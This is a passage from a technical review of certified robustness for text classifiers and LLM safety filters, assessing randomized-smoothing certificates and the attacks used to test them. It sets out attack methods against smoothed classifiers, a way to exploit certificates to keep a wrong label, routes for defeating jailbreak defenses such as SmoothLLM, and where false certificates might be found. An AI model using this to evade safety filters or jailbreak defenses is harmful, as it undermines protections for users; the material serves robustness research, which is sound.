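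They recommend that defenders release only the predicted label and keep both the certificates and the vote shares secret. Hiding only the certificates would do little, since anyone with the vote shares and the noise level can recompute them. Similarly, anyone can compute RanMASK's radius from the vote share, the masking rate and the length of the text. Secrecy would slow down an outsider, but an attacker who has the model can compute the vote shares and certificates on their own.

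On text, the first stage of the attack would probably lose most of its value. For a 38-word item with 50 candidates for each word, a certificate for four changed words rules out every text with up to four changes, but these make up only about 0.3% of the texts with up to five. On images, the attack combines the radius with a direction to move in. Words don't offer a smooth direction, so the attacker would still have to rank words and try replacements.

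The second stage applies directly to word substitution. Suppose an attacker has changed twelve words, and the smoothed classifier gives the altered text a wrong label that is certified against changes to up to three words. The attacker can restore any three of the original words and be sure the label stays wrong. The obvious choice is to undo the three replacements that look most suspicious. The attacker then gets a new certificate for the text with nine changes and repeats the process.

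Ghiasi et al. and Cullen et al. experimented only on images, so we can't use their success rates to estimate how often this would work on text. A gradual change in brightness can alter every pixel without anyone noticing, but a reader can see each of nine changed words in a 38-word item. Visible changes matter less to a spammer, who only needs the message to be readable.

### When the label ought to change

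RanMASK and CERT-ED allow any replacement word, so a certificate can guarantee that the label stays the same even when it should change. For example, an attacker could replace "good" with "bad" in a review whose verdict depends on that word.

Zeng and colleagues note that when "love" is the only positive word in a text, the smoothed classifier can label the text correctly if the program masks less than half of the words, because "love" then appears in most of the copies. But a certificate for even one changed word requires masking more than half, so no masking rate allows both. If such a text does get a certificate, the neutral words must be producing positive votes on their own, and the classifier will also call the text positive when "hate" replaces "love".

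This limits how high a valid certified accuracy can be. Suppose that changing two words could reverse the verdict of 30% of the reviews in a test set. A classifier that labels all of these reviews correctly, both before and after the change, cannot have a certified accuracy above 70% at a radius of two. A higher figure would be evidence of a fault. On SST2, where a typical sentence has about 19 words, two changes will often reverse the verdict.

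Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for sentiment classification, whereas they say fake news detection relies more on features of the whole text. They also suggest that smoothing may have reduced accuracy most on film reviews because single words such as "not" matter so much there. In CERT-ED, inserting "not" counts as one edit, so a certificate for two edits covers that insertion.

Their measure of certificate size has the same problem. It is the number of texts a certificate covers, and a higher number counts as a better result. But those texts include nonsense and reversals of meaning as well as harmless rewordings, so part of the gain may come from texts whose label should have changed.

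A fixed label can also be dangerous in spam detection. Suppose a company e-mails a genuine invoice, and the filter certifies it as legitimate for up to six edits, which was CERT-ED's median radius on spam e-mails. A fraudster who gets hold of the invoice can replace the account number and the payment link with two edits, and the certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier will still classify the e-mail as legitimate. SAFER's certificate wouldn't cover this change, because another account number isn't a synonym.

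## How is the smoothed classifier attacked, and what have the attacks shown?

To flip the smoothed classifier's label, an attacker has to eliminate the correct label's lead in the vote. TextFooler and similar attacks were built for ordinary models and must be adapted to do this well. The published results for SAFER, RanMASK and CERT-ED could overstate robustness if the attack was poorly adapted, or understate it if successes were counted carelessly.

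### Aiming at the vote

The easiest approach is a transfer attack, which alters texts to fool an ordinary classifier and then submits them to the smoothed one. In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues tried this with TextFooler on AG News, and CERT-ED's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. When TextFooler attacked CERT-ED directly, guided by CERT-ED's confidence scores, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 56.1%. The direct attack flipped about 39% of the texts that CERT-ED had classified correctly, compared with about 5% for the transfer attack, even though the transfer test used only texts on which TextFooler had already fooled the ordinary classifier.

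The gap makes sense because TextFooler picked those replacements to mislead a model that reads the whole text, while CERT-ED deletes 90% of the words before its base classifier reads the text. Few of the resulting copies contain more than one or two of the replacement words.

Salman and colleagues proposed a better target for image classifiers in 2019, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Their attack works on the smoothed probability itself instead of the base classifier's answer to a single input. For text, the attacker looks for the member x′ of the threat set with the smallest lead:

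m(x′) = p_y(x′) − (the largest p_c(x′) among the other labels)

The attack succeeds if m(x′) is below zero. The attacker has to estimate the vote shares from random copies, but counting votes is a poor way to guide the search. Suppose the base classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on each of 100 copies, and a substitution lowers this to 0.80. All 100 copies still vote for the correct label, so the attacker can see the progress only in the average probability.

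The attacker also has to average the right quantity. Neural networks produce raw scores, called logits, and convert them into probabilities, and an attacker could average either. The example below, with two labels and 100 copies of each text, shows how much this choice can matter.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies classified wrongly | 35, with a probability of 0.0001 for the correct label | 60, with a probability of 0.30 |
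| Copies classified correctly | 65, with a probability of 0.99 | 40, with a probability of 0.99 |
| Result of the vote | Correct, 65 to 35 | Wrong, 60 to 40 |
| Average probability of the correct label | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Average lead in logits | −0.24 (wrong) | +1.33 (correct) |

An attacker who averages logits would keep text A and discard text B, although only B wins the vote. A few extremely confident mistakes can dominate an average of logits, whereas each copy counts only once in a vote. The average probability ranks the two texts correctly here, but it is still above one half for text B. It is useful for searching, but the attacker still needs the vote to check whether the search has succeeded.

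### Searching through the substitutions

On text, the attacker has to try individual replacements, perhaps using the gradient of the average probability to draw up a shortlist.

A 38-word news item with 50 candidates per word has 1,900 possible one-word changes. Testing each on 100 copies takes 190,000 calls to the base classifier just to choose the first substitution.

Reusing the random draws saves most of this work. Suppose the program keeps 4 of the 38 words in each copy, as RanMASK does at 90% masking. If the attacker masks the same positions in the original and the altered text, the two copies are identical unless the changed word is one of the four kept. Only about 10.5% of the copies need a new call, so the first step drops to roughly 20,000 calls.

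Shared draws also make the comparison more accurate. If the vote is close and each text gets its own 100 random copies, the estimated difference between the two vote shares is typically off by about 7 percentage points. Changing one word can't move a vote share by more than 10.5 points, so most effects would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. With shared draws, the typical error is at most about 3 points.

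The same trick works for SAFER. If "good" and "fine" share 95 of their 100 possible replacements, the attacker can arrange for both texts to receive the same replacement 95% of the time. An attacker who stays within SAFER's table can also use the overlaps to choose which words to change, skipping those with an overlap of 1 and starting with those that have the smallest overlaps.

A greedy search that changes one word at a time, keeping only the best single change, may miss a pair of replacements that are harmless separately but damaging together. Zeng and colleagues expect SAFER to do much worse against attacks that change several words at once.

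### Mistaking luck for success

Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 altered versions of a review on 100 fresh copies each, and the correct label's true share is 0.52 for every version. None of these versions flips the smoothed classifier. But each estimated share is typically off by 0.05, so about 310 of the estimates will be below 0.50, and the lowest will be around 0.36.

An attacker who picks the lowest estimate will think the defence has failed. But a new vote with 10,000 fresh copies would put the share back near 0.52, with about a 3 in 100,000 chance of it falling below 0.5 again.

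Shared draws make the ranking of the candidates more reliable, but the attacker may still choose words that do well only on those 100 copies. The final text therefore needs to be tested on a new sample not used in the search.

TextFooler is especially prone to this error because it stops as soon as a candidate flips the label. If the correct label's true share is 0.60, a 100-copy vote goes wrong only 1.7% of the time, but an attack that tries 50 candidates with that share has a 57% chance of getting at least one wrong label. Resubmitting the "successful" text would nearly always return the correct label.

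Zeng et al. and Huang et al. both used 100 copies per prediction in their attack tests, and neither paper describes repeating the vote on the texts where the attack succeeded. Some of those successes are probably due to chance in the vote, which would make the reported accuracies under attack too low. Other features of the two studies push these accuracies up.

### When the vote hides the damage

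Zeng and colleagues ran the test missing from the SAFER paper, but on AG News instead of IMDB. They attacked SAFER and RanMASK with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. They tested two versions of each classifier, one that takes a majority vote over the copies and one that averages their logits and returns the highest-scoring label.

The table gives the attacked accuracies with BERT as the base classifier. Without smoothing, BERT's accuracy was 5.6% under TextFooler and 16.3% under BERT-Attack.

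| Classifier | TextFooler, averaged logits | TextFooler, vote | BERT-Attack, averaged logits | BERT-Attack, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 26.1% | 78.6% | 29.0% | 63.4% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 47.3% | 51.9% | 38.3% | 46.3% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 13.2% | 68.6% | 25.6% | 63.0% |

The version in the last row masks 5% of the words, which is only about two words in a typical news item. Nearly every masked copy therefore contains any given word, so the theorem can't certify even one change. When the copies' predictions are combined by vote, this version still appears more robust than the one that masks 90% of the words and has certificates. When their logits are averaged instead, it is not much more robust than ordinary BERT.

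Zeng and colleagues say smoothing interferes with how the attacks search. If nearly all the copies get the same label, deleting a single word doesn't change the score, so TextFooler can't rank the words and its search gets stuck.

They support this with the entropy of the predictions at the start of the attack, which is zero when all copies agree and rises as the votes spread out. It averaged 0.006 for SAFER, 0.025 for RanMASK at 5% masking and 0.587 for RanMASK at 90%. If these figures describe votes over 100 copies, SAFER's vote was unanimous on about nine texts in ten. An entropy of 0.587 corresponds to a 73–27 split between two labels.

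So SAFER's 78.6% is not good evidence that it resists TextFooler's substitutions. Nor is 26.1% its accuracy under a stronger attack, because switching to averaged logits changes the rule that decides the label as well as giving the attacker a better signal. Texts A and B show that the two rules can disagree in either direction, and the theorems cover only the vote. A cleaner test would let the attacker search with averaged probabilities and then classify the resulting text by vote. SAFER's accuracy in that test would probably be below 78.6%, but it can't be calculated from this table.

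Voting instead of averaging logits made less difference for the version of RanMASK with useful certificates. With RoBERTa as the base classifier and 90% masking, accuracy under TextFooler was 42.7% with averaged logits and 55.1% with a vote. At this masking rate, the copies disagree more often even before the attack, so the attacker can get some guidance from vote counts too.

On IMDB, the order reversed for two of the three attacks. Under TextFooler, RanMASK scored 23.5% with averaged logits and 18.0% with a vote. The paper gives a sample of 1,000 texts for each dataset, but all the IMDB accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests only 200 reviews. With that few, a difference of 5.5 points could easily be chance.

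Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging logits when evaluating a defence and voting when deploying it. Evaluating with averaged logits is better than relying on a greedy attack against vote counts. But voting should not reassure anyone whose attacker has the model, because that attacker can average the logits offline.

RanMASK also did better on longer texts. With a vote, its accuracy under TextFooler was 30.4% on news items of 11 to 20 words and 66.3% on items of more than 50. The average over the test set is therefore a poor guide to how well it would withstand a spammer who writes short messages. Zeng and colleagues did not see this pattern on single sentences from film reviews, where a longer sentence doesn't necessarily contain more words that express an opinion.

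### When the attack runs out of time

In CERT-ED, Huang and colleagues ran five direct attacks on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. They used the three attacks above and two that can insert words, Clare and BAE-I. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and Clare was also limited to 10,000 queries. They counted attacks that ran out of time as failures.

| Dataset and attack | Ordinary RoBERTa | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
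|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, no attack | 94.5% | 91.7% | 92.0% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 22.1% | 48.5% | 56.1% |
| AG News, Clare | 29.5% | 77.3% | 67.9% |
| IMDB, no attack | 94.8% | 86.9% | 87.9% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 8.0% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| IMDB, Clare | 50.3% | 85.5% | 82.3% |
| Satirical news, no attack | 95.5% | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Satirical news, TextFooler | 50.7% | 80.7% | 83.5% |
| Satirical news, Clare | 84.5% | 91.2% | 93.2% |

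On the satirical articles, Clare did not lower the accuracy of either smoothed classifier. All of these attacks timed out, so the result shows only that Clare couldn't finish within ten minutes.

The transfer tests can be used to check this. Huang and colleagues gave the smoothed classifiers altered articles with which Clare had fooled the ordinary classifier. CERT-ED's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 77.3%, and RanMASK's from 72.2% to 69.1%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 97 articles and a net loss of three for each classifier. So Clare can produce articles that at least the sampled classifiers get wrong, even when it isn't attacking them directly, and the direct attack missed such cases because it ran out of time.

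IMDB has the same problem to a lesser degree. The average Clare attack on RanMASK lasted 527 of the 600 seconds allowed, and Huang and colleagues say that most of the Clare and BAE-I attacks on RanMASK timed out. TextFooler took an average of 12 seconds per review against the ordinary classifier, 173 against CERT-ED and 302 against RanMASK.

A time limit on attacks favours slower defences, because attackers can make fewer queries before time runs out. CERT-ED is about three times as fast as RanMASK because its copies are much shorter. On AG News, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK. CERT-ED's lower score against Clare may simply reflect these extra queries.

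At the speed implied by the paper's certification times, the ten-minute limit allows roughly 1,700 predictions by RanMASK on a satirical article. TextFooler uses about 385 of these to rank the words of an average article. The rest are enough to try 50 replacements at each of about 26 positions, with no second attempt if the greedy search gets stuck.

The paper reports that CERT-ED was more robust than RanMASK in 38 of 50 comparisons, counting direct and transfer attacks. Some of those wins are tiny, and the one-point difference under TextFooler on IMDB is well within chance variation for 1,000 reviews. But CERT-ED's lead of almost eight points under TextFooler on AG News is too large to be chance variation, and the time limit worked against CERT-ED, so that advantage is probably real.

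Even a real gain in robustness may come from training on noisy inputs rather than from the vote. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, used the attack of Salman and colleagues to separate the effects of the two. They report that the training alone can provide robustness, and that smoothing is not effective without it. In the CERT-ED tests, only the smoothed classifiers had trained on texts with most of the words missing, so it would be useful to add a classifier with the same training but no vote.

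None of these successful attacks contradicts a certificate. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues describe limiting the attacks to the certified radius or report how many words changed in each successful text. Attacks on SAFER may also use words outside its synonym table. The figures measure practical resistance to some well-known attacks. Testing the certificates would require attacks limited to the substitutions they cover.

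### An attack inside the certified budget

In 2026, Delattre and colleagues ran an attack of this kind on a safety filter that classifies text and images together. The filter is based on LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels content as safe or unsafe. The test inputs came from a collection of hateful memes, and in each one the filter labeled the text and the image safe separately but unsafe together.

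The attacker may add up to d tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the text and change the image by up to a distance ε. The defender replaces each added token with a random one 25% of the time and adds Gaussian noise to the image. On 100 memes that at least one of the compared methods could certify, the joint method certified an average of about 3 added tokens. It also certified an average image change of 3.76 when the attacker could add one token.

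Delattre and colleagues' attack experiment covered only added tokens, not substituted words. They also computed certificates for replaced tokens, but the average radius for the joint method was only 0.33. Since a radius is a whole number, at least two thirds of the memes had no certificate for even one replacement. Delattre and colleagues explain the small radius by noting that changing one or two tokens is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe.

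The filter labels an input unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its copies, or about one in 21,700, are classified as unsafe, instead of requiring a majority. The certificate guarantees that the share stays above that threshold, so an attack would have to get more than 99.995% of the copies classified as safe to break it.

The attack follows the principle of Salman and colleagues. It estimates the safe share from 1,000 noisy copies, changes the added text using gradients, changes the image using gradients, and repeats this for 20 rounds. Delattre and colleagues ran it on 20 examples, both within the certified budget and beyond it, and reported a figure called "Safe%":

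| Attack budget | Safe% |
|---|---|
| Certified text and image budgets | 74.3 |
| Image budget 1.5 times as large | 75.3 |
| Image budget 3 times as large | 76.6 |
| Two more tokens | 76.4 |
| Four more tokens | 90.2 |

The paper concludes that the attack did not violate any certificate. Whether the table supports this depends on what Safe% means. The paper defines it as the fraction of trials in which the safe share exceeded the decision threshold. By that definition, the attack broke the certificate in 74% of trials. But the paper's next sentence compares Safe% with the 99.995% threshold, which makes sense only if Safe% is the average safe share. The appendix describes the attack procedure but doesn't define Safe%.

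The average is the more plausible reading, because the other reading would contradict the paper's conclusion. The printed percentages don't settle the question. All five, given to three decimals, are multiples of 1/2,800, a pattern that neither 20 single trials nor 20 examples with 1,000 copies each would produce.

An average below the threshold also doesn't show that every certificate survived. If the attack had pushed the safe share to 100% on 14 of the 20 examples and left it at 14% on the other six, the average would still be 74%. The paper would need to report the highest safe share or the result for each example.

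The sample of 1,000 copies per attacked input was also too small to confirm that a certificate had failed, though it could show that one had held. If all 1,000 copies come out safe, the true unsafe share could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which is 65 times the threshold. Confirming a violation at 99% confidence would take about 100,000 copies, all of them safe. However, a single unsafe vote among 1,000 fresh copies is just enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the certificate held for that input.

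A check with more copies was feasible. With smoothing of the image alone, 10,000 copies took about 156 seconds on one high-end processor, so 100,000 would take around 26 minutes per input. The attacker could keep using 1,000 copies during the search and use the larger sample only for the final text and image.

The results outside the certified budget matter most for judging the attack, because an attack strong enough to test a certificate should start to succeed there. If Safe% is the average share, tripling the image budget raised it by only about two points, and four more tokens still left it well short of 99.995%. The certificates may be very conservative, or the attack may be too weak to find violations that exist. The table also omits the safe share before the attack, so readers can't tell how much the 20 rounds achieved.

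The experiment therefore adds little to the proof. The attack targets the right quantity and stays within the right budget, but an attack this weak would probably fail to break a certificate even if the certificates were unsound.

### Where to look for a false certificate

RanMASK's disputed certificates, which depend on the averaging shortcut, are the obvious target for a word-substitution attack inside the certified radius. Zeng and colleagues did not try such an attack.

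An attacker should start with certificates for a single changed word on texts where the correct label has a small lead in the vote. For example, if RanMASK keeps 4 words of a 38-word news item and the correct label's true vote share is 0.56, the shortcut certifies the text against one changed word, given an accurate enough estimate of that share. The changed word appears in 10.5% of the copies, so to win the vote the attacker has to turn just over 57% of the copies that contain it from correct to wrong.

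This is plausible, since the attacker could put "playoffs" into an item about banking. In a copy with only three other visible words, that could well be enough to change the predicted topic.

Certificates for five words are much harder to refute. At a vote share of 0.92, the attacker has to flip the vote on 94% of the copies that keep at least one of the five changed words. In 83% of those copies, only one changed word is visible, next to three original ones, and it would have to outweigh them almost every time.

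The attacker first tries replacements for the word with the most correct votes at risk, using shared draws and average probabilities.

For a text this short, the final check doesn't need statistics. At the speed Huang and colleagues measured for RanMASK on AG News, classifying all 73,815 possible copies would take about a minute, so anyone with the model could classify every copy of the original and altered texts and find out for certain whether the certificate was false.

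## Do the guarantees carry over to large language models?

The proofs behind SAFER, RanMASK and CERT-ED assume nothing about the base classifier except its vote shares, so a language model with billions of parameters can replace BERT without any change to the theorems. But a language model writes text instead of choosing a label, and each vote takes far more compute. Developers also often add a second model that rewrites or filters the random copies, which can invalidate a certificate if the proof doesn't account for that model.

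### Turning answers into labels

Two answers to the same prompt rarely match word for word, so if every distinct answer counted as its own label, almost every copy would vote for a different one. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge, usually another language model, to reduce the answers to a few labels. The labels might be "harmful" and "harmless", the commands a robot accepts, or groups of answers with the same meaning.

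The simplest way to keep the theorem valid is to treat the language model and its judge together as the base classifier. The certificate then covers the judge's verdicts, whether or not they are right. Seferis and colleagues want a guarantee about the answers themselves, so they correct for the judge's error rate ε. If q is a lower bound on the share of answers to which the judge gives a label, the true share is at least

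(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

When q is above 0.5, this is never less than q. They conclude that a program can safely ignore the judge's mistakes as long as ε is below 0.5. That holds only because their theorem assumes the judge makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate. Suppose a judge labels 10% of harmful answers as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake. If it labels 52% of all answers as harmless, only 46.7% actually are, so most of the answers are harmful.

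Grouping answers by meaning also conflicts with the theorem, which requires each copy's label to depend only on that copy. The procedure compares each new answer with the earlier ones and adds it to a group that matches. But answer A can be close enough to B, and B to C, without A being close enough to C, so a copy's label can depend on which answers came before it. Seferis and colleagues certify against noise on images and leave changes to words for future work.

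Certification can require a great deal of computation. Chen and colleagues drew a million copies of each prompt for their certificates, and the full set of tests took about two weeks on eight high-end processors. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers a guarantee that requires less computation but holds only on average over inputs. One version needs just one random copy of each example in a calibration set. The proof assumes that the unaltered test input is drawn in the same way as the calibration examples, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses which text to start from.

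### A guarantee that depends on the attacker's string

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) defends against prompts to which an attacker has added a string of characters to make the model comply with a harmful request. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. A judge decides whether the model complied with each copy, and SmoothLLM returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

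The certificate assumes that the added string is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. The rest is a calculation of how likely the random changes are to hit at least k characters of the string. Suppose a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character added string, and the program changes 24 random characters in each of ten copies. On average, about 10 of the changes in a copy fall in the string, and at least 8 do so 86% of the time. If k is 8, the probability that at least five of the ten copies are harmless is 99.9%.

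Some evidence supports the assumption. Robey and colleagues found that the attack strings they tested were brittle, which makes sense if the search that produced them didn't select for strings that survive random changes. They also report that SmoothLLM resisted an adaptive version of one known attack. But k-instability is a property of the attacker's string, and an attacker doesn't have to use a string that has it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explicitly states that the guarantee holds if the prompt is k-unstable.

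RanMASK's certificate is based on a measured vote on the original text, whereas SmoothLLM's starts from the attacked prompt and assumes the main thing a defender would want to prove.

The assumption also fails for some known strings. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often strings from two existing attacks still worked after random changes, using two models with 7 billion parameters from 2023. The success rate fell roughly exponentially with the number of changed characters but did not reach zero. On one model, their fitted curve was

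success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which levels off at 1.3% however many characters change. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one, under which a string with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε. The chance that a single copy is harmless is then at least

(1 − ε) × P[at least k of the changed characters fall in the string]

With k = 8 and ε = 0.05, this gives 82% for the prompt above, and a ten-copy vote succeeds 99.6% of the time.

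This is more realistic, but the formula needs an ε that holds for the particular string in the prompt, while the fitted curve is an average over many strings. Suppose that 5% of an attacker's strings survive any random change and the other 95% never survive 8 changes. The average ε is 0.05, so the formula gives a guaranteed success rate of 99.6%. But the defence almost always stops the fragile strings and never stops the robust ones, so its actual success rate is about 95%. More copies raise the guaranteed figure towards 100% without helping against the robust strings, which an attacker would choose to send.

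The average may also include strings that never worked. The fitted curve starts at about 30% with no characters changed. If that is accurate, the 4.4% of strings that still work after six changes are about one in seven of those that worked originally.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker cannot adapt the string to the random copies, and they list as a limitation that their fitted curves may not hold for other attacks and models. Their figure is best read as a forecast of how SmoothLLM will perform against attacks like the ones they measured, not as a certificate in the sense used for SAFER or CERT-ED.

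### Checking every erased version

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which needs no assumption about what the added string contains. It uses a safety filter, a model that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. To protect against up to d tokens added at the end of a prompt, erase-and-check runs the filter on the prompt as received, then with the last token erased, then the last two, and so on up to d. It flags the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

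If an attacker adds at most d tokens to a harmful prompt, one of the erased versions that erase-and-check tests is the original prompt. So if the filter catches the original, erase-and-check catches every such extended version. The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, which anyone can measure. If the filter always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the individual certificate has no failure probability, because there are no vote shares to estimate.

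However, the guarantee covers only added tokens. Erasing tokens cannot restore a word the attacker has replaced, so erase-and-check provides no certificate against word substitution. Even for added tokens, the number of checks depends on where the attacker can put them. With d = 20, erase-and-check needs 21 checks if the tokens can only go at the end. If the attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere and the resulting prompt has 40 tokens, it needs 10,701.

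The guarantee also doesn't limit how often harmless prompts are flagged by mistake, and every extra check adds another chance of that. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its mistakes on the 21 versions were independent, 19% of harmless prompts would be flagged. The mistakes are probably related, which would lower that figure.

### The knapsack bound and its certified sizes

Chen and colleagues certify a safety detector against token replacement. To solve the knapsack problem described earlier, they sort the copies by how much less likely each is to come from the altered text than from the original, then take copies from the top of the list until they make up the vote share.

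For masking, the list has only two kinds of copies. Suppose the program masks each token independently with probability β, and the attacker replaces d tokens. A copy can come from both texts only if the program masked all d positions, which has probability β^d. If p is the share of "unsafe" votes on the original prompt, the share on the altered prompt is at least

p − (1 − β^d)

Chen and colleagues' other method replaces tokens with random ones from the whole vocabulary. Any copy can come from either text, though usually with very different probabilities, so the program sorts the copies into more groups. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the bound is almost the same as for masking. All the reported sizes come from the version of the problem that allows a copy to be split between labels. The tighter yes-or-no version can take exponentially long to solve, and they did not run it.

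The detectors were built from four language models released in 2023 and 2024, all since superseded, and tested on 50 harmful requests. The program altered 10% of the tokens or characters. The table gives the average certified number of replacements.

| Noise | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, masking | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Tokens, random replacement | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 |
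| Characters, random replacement | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 |

The last row uses the same kind of noise as SmoothLLM. These figures are very small, but they hold for any replacements within the radius because, unlike SmoothLLM's certificate, they don't depend on how noise affects the attacker's changes.

The guarantees may not be able to cover many more token changes on such short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker could change before a request stopped being harmful, and got an average of 2.12. A detector that keeps its label beyond that point is flagging requests that are no longer harmful.

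In a different test, the certified size rose to 6.41 tokens for Llama-3-8B. The program left the first ten tokens of the prompt alone, added padding at the end, and altered 25% of the remaining tokens. The certificate covers replacements among those remaining tokens, but it doesn't cover an attacker appending six arbitrary tokens, because the method has no proof for insertions or deletions.

### Why the threshold is so low

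These certificates would not exist under majority voting. With β at 0.1, replacing a single token can leave the original and altered texts with only 10% of their copies in common. Even a unanimous "unsafe" vote on the original would then guarantee only 10% of the vote on the altered text. CERT-ED avoids this by deleting most of the words, but a detector can't recognise a short harmful request from one word in ten.

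Chen and colleagues instead flag a prompt when the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds 4.6 in 100,000, and Delattre and colleagues also use a threshold far below one half. The theorem allows any threshold. The next table shows what the masking bound then requires when β is 0.1. The third column gives the share of "unsafe" votes guaranteed after the attack if the original vote is truly unanimous. The last column gives the number of copies needed for a 95% chance of at least one "unsafe" vote at that share.

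| Replaced tokens | "Unsafe" share needed on the original | Highest share the bound can guarantee | Copies needed to see one "unsafe" vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90005 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.99005 | 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.99905 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.99995 | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 5 | impossible | 0.001% | no certificate |

When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times to make it longer, the average certified size for masking came close to the limit. It was 3.88 tokens with β at 0.1, where the limit is four, and 6.84 with β at 0.25, where the limit is seven.

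The last column gives the best case. A certificate only guarantees a share of "unsafe" votes above the threshold, and at exactly 4.6 in 100,000, a filter needs about 65,000 copies for a 95% chance of getting at least one. With 1,000 copies, it would get one only 4.5% of the time and would otherwise pass the prompt as safe. The gap between the smoothed classifier and the sampled one is therefore much wider here than under majority voting, where 1,000 copies are often enough.

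Flagging any prompt that gets at least one "unsafe" vote across 65,000 copies is also an incomplete solution. A harmless prompt with a true "unsafe" share of 1 in 100,000 is below the threshold, but this rule would flag it 48% of the time.

The number 4.6 in 100,000 comes from a sample size. Chen and colleagues drew 100,000 copies of each of a set of harmless prompts and looked at prompts for which no copy came out as unsafe. The 99% upper limit on the true share is then

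1 − 0.01^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.000046

With a million copies, the limit would have been ten times lower. The calculation applies to one prompt at a time, and the researchers chose the threshold on the same prompts, so they rightly say that it doesn't establish a false-alarm rate for harmless prompts in general.

That rate matters because all the certificates depend on this threshold. Across six configurations, the average certified size for masking fell from 1.64 tokens at a threshold of 4.6 in 100,000 to 1.15 at 1 in 1,000 and 0.89 at 1 in 100. At 1 in 10 it was necessarily zero, because the bound can't guarantee more than a 10% share after one replacement.

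A low threshold also makes it impossible to certify harmless prompts. Even if a prompt's "unsafe" share is zero, the theorem doesn't rule out that replacing one token could raise it to 90%, far above the threshold. A user who rewords a harmless question therefore has no guarantee that the filter will still let it through.

### Rewriting the copies

Language models can perform poorly on text full of masks or random words, so Chen and colleagues pass each noisy copy through a second model that tries to restore the text before it goes to the detector. The certificate remains valid because the second model receives only the noisy copy and therefore counts as part of the base classifier.

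Using a language model to restore masked text can raise or lower the vote share. With GPT-4o restoring the text for a Llama-3-8B detector, the average certified size was 2.76 tokens, compared with 1.82 for a model trained specifically to undo noise. Two smaller language models followed the instructions so badly that the certified size fell to zero. The GPT-4o average is above 2.12, the manual estimate of the point at which a request stops being harmful. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can rebuild a harmful-looking request from the context even after an attacker has changed the harmful part.

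The guarantee depends on the order of the steps. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses a trained network to help make copies of the prompt that should preserve its meaning. If a model rewrites the original prompt directly, the noise depends on the text, as in RanMASK's language-model version, and the number of changed words no longer limits how far the vote can move.

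### Does CluCERT's proof cover its filter?

*CluCERT* rewrites and also filters. Its procedure has four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the text by importance, and the program keeps a fixed number of them.
2. The program hides randomly chosen words and fills the gaps with similar words.
3. Another model turns each copy into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program groups copies with similar meanings and discards all but the largest group.
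4. The language model labels the remaining copies, and the program computes a certified radius from their votes.

The paper's first theorem bounds the vote over all the copies. The second shows that the radius grows if filtering raises the correct label's share and lowers the others on the original text. Neither theorem bounds how much the filtered vote can change when an attacker alters the text, and a certificate requires such a bound.

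The filtered vote can change completely, as a small example that is not from the paper shows. A text has 20 words, and each copy keeps one word and replaces the other 19 with fixed words, so there are 20 possible copies. Eleven copies form one group and vote positive, and the other nine form a second group and vote negative. The filter keeps only the larger group, so the filtered vote is 100% positive.

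An attacker who changes two words affects 10% of the copies, so Δ is 0.10. Even with γ, the paper's name for the factor that multiplies Δ, at its most cautious value of 1, the program computes

1 − 0 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.80

and issues a certificate. But if the two affected copies move from the positive group to the negative one, the negative group has eleven copies and the positive group nine. The filter now keeps the negative group, and the filtered vote is 100% negative. Without the filter, the original lead was only 0.10, and the program would have correctly refused a certificate.

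A filter is safe if it applies a fixed rule to each copy separately and the program still counts the rejected copies in the total, because rejection then works like an extra label. CluCERT's filter compares the copies with one another, and the paper also describes comparing them with the input text, which the attacker controls. Counting the rejected copies would usually remove most of the gain, because the filter enlarges the lead by leaving them out.

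Turning the filter off would not by itself make the certificates sound. The proof assumes that hiding a changed word makes the two copies identical, but the program appears to fill each gap with a synonym of the word it hid. If the attacker has replaced "good" with "dreadful", the filler will be a synonym of "dreadful", so the change still affects the copies even when the program hides that position.

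The proof defines the factor γ as a worst case over all texts and positions, which is valid. The paper then replaces γ with the vote share, assuming that the label doesn't depend on which words the copy keeps. RanMASK takes the same shortcut, and it can produce false certificates here for the same reason.

The radius also applies to the shortened text from step 1. Changing one word of the full text may lead the language model to keep different words, which could change several words in the shortened text.

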